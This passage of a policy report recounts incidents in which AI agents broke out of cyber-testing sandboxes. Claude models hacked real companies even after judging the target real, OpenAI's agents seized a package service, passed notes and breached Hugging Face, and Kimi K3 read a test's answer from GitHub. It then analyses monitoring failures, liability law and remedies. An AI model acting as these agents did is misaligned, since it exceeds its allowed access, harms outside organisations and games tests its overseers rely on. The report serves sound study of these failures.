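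In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, Claude eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Early in the run, Claude had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that the internet it was using was simulated.

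An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company was real. Anthropic sees the decision to stop as consistent with newer models behaving better, but acknowledges that three incidents without a controlled comparison can't establish that they do.

The models had their usual safety training but not the classifiers and misuse monitoring used with the public versions. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. They would also have kept the test from measuring much. Isolation was the missing safeguard that mattered, and either company could have ensured it by checking the connection before the tests began. Watching the logs during the tests would have revealed the problem sooner. Unlike the free-riding in the economic models, this kind of gap can come from a misunderstanding, even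 if neither company was trying to save money.

The earliest incidents date from April, and Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was working with them to repair the damage, but the organisations had already been exposed for up to three months.

Irregular was also involved when Meta's closed-weight Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test. According to MacCarthy, Irregular had misconfigured the environment, and the model reached the internet and altered an outside company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. Sharing a contractor saves each developer the expense of building its own test environments, but one contractor's weak procedures can then affect several developers.

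### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI used its own infrastructure to run the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were copies of a model working with software tools. They ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and meant only for internal use, though some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it.

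The warnings began in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another in the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using the notes, and instances of forbidden internet access, around May 26. On June 27 a security monitor detected suspicious network activity, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' heavy use caused an outage of the service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the known weaknesses and resumed cyber tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through another flaw.

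Between July 11 and 13 they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, apparently looking for material that would help with their test questions. They downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side.

According to OpenAI's report, the company already had systems that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had applied them mainly when staff used its models for coding, and much less in research and testing. It has since extended the monitoring, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

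Better instructions might have helped too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running the test with the software and instructions from its public coding product could cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. Instructions are inexpensive to add. But OpenAI designed these experiments after it knew what had gone wrong, and a different model might have found another route.

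The test questions also contributed. Of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, 198 (about 22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their notes. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude likewise went looking elsewhere after it couldn't reach its intended target. Removing broken or impossible tasks is therefore a safeguard, but testers may not know in advance which tasks are impossible, and very hard tasks are useful for measuring the best models.

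Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and secure its systems. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), safeguards on the public versions of American frontier models hindered its analysis, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The attacking agents had run without OpenAI's public safeguards.

The evidence for the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently analyse only the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decisions made in May and June, when stopping would have been easiest.

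### The Kimi K3 test

Frontier Security, an American start-up, ran the test in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model trained by Moonshot AI, reportedly broke out of a sandbox. The start-up used Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. News reports in August described the sandbox as the British government's, but the institute told Insurance Journal (2026) that it had no part in the test. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, places the tests in the UK, perhaps because the software is British.

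Frontier's own account, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), is less dramatic than the headlines. According to Frontier, the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kimi K3 discovered this, downloaded the test's public files and read the answer, without attacking anyone.

Frontier had not meant to allow internet access. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" in a statement quoted in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026). It objected that users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that it publishes guidance on how to do so. Frontier could have closed the gap by removing GitHub from the list of permitted sites. Moonshot could perhaps have trained the model not to take such shortcuts. The incident did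 little harm, spoiling a test result for Frontier.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that the episode was still worrying because Kimi K3 is public and lacks guardrails, which makes it "a very good hacking model". Cheating on one test is weak evidence for that. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI is stronger evidence, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting offensive work.

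The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports Frontier's comparison with the American cases, in which the models were unreleased or the testers had lowered their safeguards. Closed-weight models usually have more protection than they do in such a test, but anyone who downloads Kimi K3's weights can set up similar conditions. This difference in exposure doesn't mean that Kimi K3 is more inclined to attack outsiders. The American models did more harm when they got out, and Kimi K3 had far fewer places to go.

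### How often this happens, and whether money would have helped

The only rate among these cases comes from Anthropic's review, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It covers one company's cyber tests and includes only the intrusions that the review found. The number of incidents also depends on the counting method. Anthropic described three incidents in July, while a tracking site that Paganini cites listed seven for the company by August 10.

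The known cases are also a poor sample. PIRG happened to test Kumma, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that never searches has nothing to report and may look safer than one that does. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Security specialists told Axios in *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) that agents leaving their test environments was not new, and were surprised that AI companies lacked the controls to detect it as it happened.

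It is just as hard to tell whether more spending would have prevented these failures. Frontier needed to change one setting. OpenAI had paid for a monitor that worked on June 27, but its staff let the test continue. Those look like failures of attention or judgement, but attention costs money too, since someone needs time to read and investigate the alerts. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts go to people on call day and night. If they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Staffing this system is a recurring cost, and false alarms also delay research.

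OpenAI and Anthropic had the most robust public products in FAR.AI's tests, so a company's investment in its products is a poor indicator of how well it protects its test systems. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they also run very capable models through a very large number of tests and have published more about what went wrong than most developers have.

### Remedies before and after release

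Suspending a customer is the quickest remedy used in these cases, since OpenAI needed only one decision to stop serving FoloToy. Suspension works only while the deployer depends on the developer's service and has no substitute. A toymaker that lost access to OpenAI could put an open-weight model in the same toy, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

Pausing gives a developer time to repair its own systems. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated entry, says that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. A company racing its competitors loses ground when it pauses, and the pause delays tests that would reveal other dangers.

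Changing contractors' duties costs less and directly addresses the gap between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic promised to check its contractors more rigorously, and its later rules on isolation and monitoring require them to do more of the work. Contractors will probably recover some of the cost of that work through higher fees. A developer can enforce these duties because it decides who gets an unreleased model.

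| Remedy | While the weights are private | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a deployer | Developer can do it at once | A host can drop its own customer, who can use another host or a private copy |
| Pausing training | Delays the next model and any new risks | Still delays the next model but does nothing about existing copies |
| Pausing tests | Developer can stop its own tests and its contractors' | Developer can stop only its own; anyone else can continue |
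| Stricter duties for contractors | Developer can make them a condition of access | Developer can bind only testers it hires |
| Isolation and monitoring | Developer or contractor can provide them | Whoever runs the copy can provide them, if willing |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer can stop serving it | Hubs and hosts can remove it, but downloaded copies remain |

Frontier's test of Kimi K3 shows how little control a developer has after release. Moonshot could not have told Frontier how to set up its sandbox, and it can't stop others from repeating the mistake with a less restricted network. Safer defaults in shared software such as Inspect could help because they would reach testers who have no relationship with the developer, but they would not stop someone who wants the model to attack real systems.

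MacCarthy thinks governments can still restrict a dangerous model after its weights are public. Most people get weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud, and a US ban could apply to both. He compares this with gun bans, which work without stopping every criminal. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who objects that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would mostly hurt legitimate American users. MacCarthy concedes that companies outside US jurisdiction are the harder problem and proposes cooperation with China. A ban would probably keep a model out of ordinary products such as toys, but it would do much less to stop a skilled attacker who already has a copy.

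He also argues that removable safeguards are still worth having, since people can strip safety features from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. But open-weight and closed models differ more in this respect than he suggests, because a customer normally has to fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service, where the developer can refuse the job or close the account.

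His case for testing open-weight models before release is stronger. In August 2026 Meta was planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of the model that had altered another company's systems. Until it published them, Meta could repeat the tests in a properly isolated environment, retrain the model or keep it private.

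## How law and contracts divide the cost

Suppose a company, the developer, trains a language model and publishes its weights. A second company, the modifier, fine-tunes the model on home-repair manuals and weakens its refusals so that it will talk freely about solvents and power tools. A cloud firm, the host, runs the modified model and sells access to it. A start-up, the chatbot company, uses that service to build a home-repair chatbot for the public.

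The chatbot then tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes damage her lungs. Separately, a criminal rents the same model from the host and uses it to write software that shuts down a wholesaler for a week. The law can make the four companies do safety work beforehand, or make them compensate the victims afterwards. Contracts can move those costs from one company to another.

### European duties on the developer

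The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider that releases a model for free still has these duties if the release is part of a commercial activity. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so the duties do not pass to the repository's operator.

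The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers do not have to keep the documentation for authorities, give the information to builders or appoint a representative. They must still publish some information about using the model, including its capabilities and limitations, so the chatbot company would have something to work from.

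To get this exemption, the developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model for free. A licence that allows only research, or that charges companies with many users, doesn't qualify. Under the guidelines, a developer can still check users' identities and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. It can also sell hosting, as Alibaba does with Qwen, as long as people can get the model without paying.

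The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The provider must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. If the developer in the example used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it has these duties even though it earns nothing from the weights.

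A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. But the Commission will not accept that safeguards have made it safe enough to be excluded from the category. Safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce risk, so a developer can't use cheap refusal training to avoid the more expensive testing.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream companies. Open-weight developers therefore incur most of their compliance costs only once.

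The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies. The office expects to continue these discussions and to use its formal powers when they are not enough. How much a developer has to spend may therefore depend on what it negotiates with the office.

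### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify how much a company can change a model before taking on the provider's duties. The Commission says the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether changing the model took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

In the example, a third of 2.4 × 10²⁵ is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the modifier used 10²² FLOP on its home-repair manuals, it used about 0.04% of the original amount, far below the threshold. A modifier that doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure should use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

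The test measures compute, which is a poor guide to danger. In the experiment on protein models described earlier, restoring the ability that filtering had removed took less than 0.5% of the original training compute. The modifier would have to use more than 66 times as much to reach the threshold. A company could remove every refusal from a model and publish the result while staying far below the threshold.

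The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a company had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But its FAQ says companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third, so a company below that level would feel safe. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The high threshold makes sense because thousands of small companies fine-tune models, usually for harmless purposes, and most could not afford a provider's paperwork. The Commission says the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification would change a model's risks, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. On that reading, the developer in the example has to consider in its risk assessment that someone will weaken the refusals. If its model were below the systemic-risk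 threshold, no company in the chain would have to make that assessment.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier takes on all the testing and reporting duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, recommends that companies address this uncertainty in their contracts. That advice is hard to follow when the modifier downloaded the model without negotiating with anyone.

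### What the host and the chatbot company owe

The host probably has very few duties under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If storing a model doesn't make a repository its provider, running the model under the developer's or modifier's name presumably doesn't make the host its provider either. So the company best placed to screen the criminal's requests has no clear duty to do so under these rules.

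The chatbot company does have duties. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company that builds a chatbot on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is the provider of an AI *system*. The AI Act reserves the word "deployer" for whoever uses the finished system in their work, such as an employer that buys a chatbot to screen job applicants.

For ordinary chatbots, the main duties concern disclosure. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, providers must design chatbots placed on the market after August 2, 2026 so that users know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2 have until December 2 to add the marks. Tse and colleagues point out that a private user of open weights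 can run the model without any marking, or remove marking built into the weights. The chatbot company therefore pays to label even harmless repair tips, while a criminal running open weights can leave output unlabeled.

The Act requires much more of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed these rules until December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties of employers and other organisations that use the systems start on the same dates. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards, which had made compliance more expensive than they expected.

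Two details give companies some control over their costs. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so their makers have a reason to leave them unchanged. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's draft guidance also treats a system sold for general use as high-risk unless its provider rules out the high-risk uses. The chatbot company could therefore avoid a large compliance bill by stating clearly that its product is for home repair and not for hiring.

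If the company sold a high-risk version, it would need a written agreement with its model supplier covering the information and technical access it requires. The Omnibus exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from such agreements, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A developer whose weights anyone can download may therefore need agreements with companies it doesn't know about. It is unclear how the authorities will apply this.

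The Omnibus also directly requires safeguards. From December 2, 2026, it bans placing on the EU market any AI system whose purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification. The law's introduction lists data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. It also states that the corrective measures expected after misuse depend on how the provider released the system, and gives "open-source releases" as an example.

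This rule divides the safety work according to how much control each party has over the model. Before release, an open-weight developer can clean its data and train the model to refuse requests, as any other developer can. After release, it only has to make corrections that are reasonable for a developer without access to the copies. If a user needs significant technical skill to break the safeguards, the developer has probably met its duty. But removing a model's refusals gets easier every year, so a modification that counts as significant today may soon stop counting as one.

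### Compensation for victims

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who pays when a defective product injures someone. It imposes strict liability, so the victim has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

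The customer with damaged lungs would therefore probably sue the chatbot company. She wouldn't have to work out whether the bad advice came from the original training, the home-repair manuals or the chatbot's instructions. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they may presume that the product was defective. According to Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive*, courts also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The delay to the high-risk rules leaves victims with fewer such breaches to cite until 2027 or 2028.

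She may have claims against the other companies too. Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now* lists makers of components and providers of related services among those who can be liable. A chatbot needs someone to run its model, so the host might count as either. The modifier could also be liable. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and puts it back on the market, legally becomes its manufacturer. The directive has no one-third test, so a modifier that has no obligations under the AI Act could still owe compensation.

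The developer has the best chance of avoiding liability, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion would probably cover a university that published the model. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its cloud service would have a weaker case, though courts have yet to decide which releases count as commercial. The exclusion doesn't protect the chatbot company, because a manufacturer that puts free software into a commercial product may be liable for the software's defects.

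The rules on updates may favour open release too. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A closed-weight developer that can patch its model therefore stays responsible for problems that appear later, including those caused by missing security updates. An open-weight developer could argue that it lost control on the day it published the weights. If courts accept this, developers can reduce their liability by giving up the ability to fix their models. But a court might equally decide that publishing a corrected version counts as supplying an update.

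The wholesaler has no claim under the directive, because only individuals can bring one. The same would apply to Hugging Face after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The directive therefore doesn't help businesses harmed by misuse, which most of the safeguards tested by FAR.AI and UK AISI were meant to prevent. These businesses have to rely on national laws, which usually require them to prove fault. The EU had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

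The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 ten states had published drafts and only Hungary had passed its law. Matheson reported on December 4 that Ireland had not published a draft, although the government said it would meet the deadline. If a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones.

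Britain may also treat software and AI systems as products under strict liability. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed this on October 8, 2026, and plans a final report in late 2027.

### American thresholds and federal review

American state laws on frontier AI focus on developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They must publish basic information when they release such a model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which amendments brought close to California's law, uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

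The developer in the example trained its model with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold, so it has no obligations under SB 53. The modifier would be covered only if its own computing exceeded the threshold. The law doesn't cover the host or the chatbot company, because neither trains frontier models, although large cloud companies such as Google may be covered because they also develop their own models.

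The revenue threshold protects small companies, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is when the developer gives it away. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of California's threshold. At that revenue, Z.ai would be exempt from the heavier duties even if it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although its models are among the most capable that anyone can download.

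At the federal level, the dispute is over a voluntary programme in which the government reviews advanced models for safety. MacCarthy writes that little is known about the programme, except that it apparently excludes open-weight models. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The campaign originally opposed restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for alleged copying from American models.

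American start-ups rely on cheap Chinese and American weights, and supporters of open models reasonably worry that delaying these weights for review would help the large closed-weight companies that already have lawyers and testing teams. Review might also achieve little if users can remove the safeguards the reviewers approve.

MacCarthy accepts that a general ban on open models would be a mistake, but he doesn't think this justifies exempting them from review. In his view, a company should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it later publishes the weights. He also argues that requiring every model to pass a review before entering the American market would give the United States something to offer China in talks on AI safety, which it loses by exempting open models.

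The exemption could also affect whether developers publish their weights. He calls the programme "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse to take part risk export controls or other intervention. If review takes time and money, and a developer can avoid it by publishing its weights, the exemption rewards releases that nobody can reverse. The saving would be too small to sway a company that earns billions from closed models, but it might sway one that is undecided between closed and open release.

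### Chinese rules on services

China's rules place more of the burden on whoever runs a service. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the country's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in China, including through an API. Those companies are responsible for what their models generate. If they find a customer using the service for something illegal, they must act, for example by restricting or suspending the account.

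In the example, the chatbot company would be covered, and so would the host if it sold access to the public. The host would have to act against the criminal once it noticed him. Neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's law clearly imposes that duty on it. But the measures were written for unlawful content, and *Beyond the Binary* finds that they cover the particular problems of advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected abilities, less thoroughly.

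Guidance fills some of that gap. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards body, recommends that open-source developers and communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security duties. This recommendation isn't binding by itself. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework also began in 2024 as guidance without penalties, though regulators can later turn guidance into binding standards.

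The table shows where each company in the example stands. It assumes that all four operate commercially in the place concerned.

| Company | EU AI Act | EU product liability | California's SB 53 | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full duties above 10²⁵ FLOP; fewer for smaller open models | Possible if the release is commercial | Not covered below 10²⁶ FLOP | Covered only if it offers a public service |
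| Modifier | No provider duties below about a third of the original compute | Treated as manufacturer if the change is substantial | Not covered unless it uses frontier-scale compute | Covered only if it offers a public service |
| Host | Probably none for running the model | Possible, as supplier of a component or service | Not covered as a host | Covered if it serves the public |
| Chatbot company | Disclosure and marking; more for high-risk uses from December 2027 | Treated as manufacturer | Not covered | Covered |

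### Licences, usage policies and indemnities

A licence sets the conditions for using a model, and most open licences also protect the developer from claims. Under Apache 2.0, the most common licence among leading open models, the developer provides the model "as is" and disclaims liability as far as the law allows. A company further down the chain may sell its own customers a warranty, but it must do so at its own expense and cover any claims that the warranty brings on the original developers. For example, if the host promises the chatbot company that the model is safe and it isn't, the developer doesn't have to pay for the broken promise.

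These disclaimers work between companies, but under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured person. The customer with damaged lungs can therefore sue despite the disclaimers. Contracts between the companies then determine which of them bears the final cost.

A usage policy, which forbids certain uses of a service, is much easier to enforce than a licence on downloaded weights because the developer or host can close a violator's account. OpenAI stopped serving the maker of the Kumma teddy bear without going to court. To enforce a licence after download, a developer has to discover a breach on a machine it can't see, identify the user, sue in a country whose courts will hear the case, and prove a loss. Even if the developer wins, the user might still keep a copy. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight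 models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

The developer also pays for enforcement, though it gains little from it. If the model was free, the developer has lost no sale, and the people harmed by the misuse would get none of the money it won. It would sue only to protect its reputation or to discourage others. Suing a host would make more sense, but most open licences don't require hosts to screen requests.

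An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses if a particular thing goes wrong. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI products, on condition that they used the built-in filters and other protections. Such a condition gives customers a financial reason to leave safeguards switched on, even if no regulator requires it. The promise covered only copyright, though, and a company would take a much bigger risk by offering to cover every harm from misuse.

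Indemnities tend to follow bargaining power. A large cloud company can require a start-up to cover any claims arising from the start-up's chatbot, while a bank can require the same cloud company to cover claims against the bank. The chatbot company may find nobody in the open-weight chain willing to indemnify it, which is one drawback of using free weights. An indemnity is worth no more than its giver can pay. If the modifier has indemnified the chatbot company but has only $1 million, and a court awards the customer $3 million, the chatbot company must pay the other $2 million itself.

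### The case for charging developers

Developers can prevent some harms more cheaply than anyone else. Only they can filter the original training data, and they do it once for everybody. In a hypothetical case, 200 chatbot companies would each spend $20,000 to build a classifier that screens for dangerous advice, or $4 million in total. If the developer could build an equally good one for $500,000 and publish it with the weights, the same protection would cost an eighth as much. Developers are also few and easy to find, and the largest can afford this work.

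The main objection to making open-weight developers liable for misuse is that they may not profit from the harmful uses and can't control them. A university, for example, couldn't insure itself against everything strangers might do with its work. Developers who had to pay for every misuse of a free model would probably stop publishing. Researchers would then lose models they can inspect, and small companies would depend more on a few closed suppliers.

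This objection is much stronger against open-ended liability than against duties that apply before release. Developers can estimate the cost of required data filtering and testing in advance, and thresholds can exempt small projects. The EU's rules for systemic risk come close to this arrangement. They seem less suitable for moderately capable specialised models, such as biological ones, which may be dangerous even when trained with a small fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP.

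### The case for charging hosts

A host sees the requests, earns money from each one and can refuse further ones. It could have noticed that the criminal was writing destructive software, while the developer, the modifier and the chatbot company had no way of knowing. One host may serve hundreds of products, so screening by the host also saves the company behind each product the expense of doing its own. Most hosts are registered companies with bank accounts, which makes them easier to sue or inspect than someone with a copy of the model at home.

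But a criminal blocked by a filter can move to a host in another country or run the model himself. Strict duties could then push dangerous users to unmonitored systems while honest hosts pay to comply. Screening can also mean storing other people's requests, which some of Anthropic's business customers have resisted. Small hosts would also find it harder than Amazon or Microsoft to afford monitoring staff, so the market might become more concentrated.

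This risk is smaller for the largest open-weight models, because most people would have to rent the hardware to run them. Rules for hosts would therefore be most useful for the most capable models, at least until cheaper hardware or better compression lets people run them at home.

### The case for charging deployers

The chatbot company chose the market, wrote the instructions and took the customer's money. It knows that people will ask about cleaning products, which the developer of a general-purpose model might never think to test. It is also the company the injured customer knows by name. These are good reasons for the Product Liability Directive to start with the company that sells the finished product, and they also apply to a toymaker that puts a chatbot into a teddy bear.

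But deployers are often small, and building on open weights gives them more to do. Most closed models sold through APIs come with some safety mechanisms, such as filters on requests and answers, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 specialists. A company that uses an open model has to find such tools itself, and the tools often duplicate one another or don't work together. Weak rules aimed only at deployers could also lead developers to do less about safety, as happens in one of the economic models.

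Liability also has less effect on a small company with limited assets. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $100,000 a year would remove that risk. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the company has only $2 million to lose, its own expected loss is $20,000 a year, and it saves money by going without the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer would have to pay the full claim and would charge more to cover a chatbot without the safeguard. Insurers would first need enough data to set a price, and they have little experience of rare, very large AI accidents.

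### The case for public money

Public money could pay for free, reliable filters that any deployer can install, as well as the research on tamper resistance mentioned earlier. François and colleagues argue that making safety tools easier to use can be a powerful complement to regulation. Public funding also avoids the harm that liability could do to universities and volunteer projects. When nobody can sue a model's developer, it may be the only source of money for protections against the model, such as faster vaccine development or help for small businesses that need to repair their software.

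With public funding, taxpayers would cover risks created by some of the world's most valuable companies. If a developer expects the state to pay for filters and clean up afterwards, it has less reason to invest in either. Governments could recover part of the money through a levy on the largest developers and hosts, with small firms and research projects exempt. But a levy based on revenue would collect little from a company that gives away a powerful model, and one based on training compute would miss someone who modified the model to remove its refusals.
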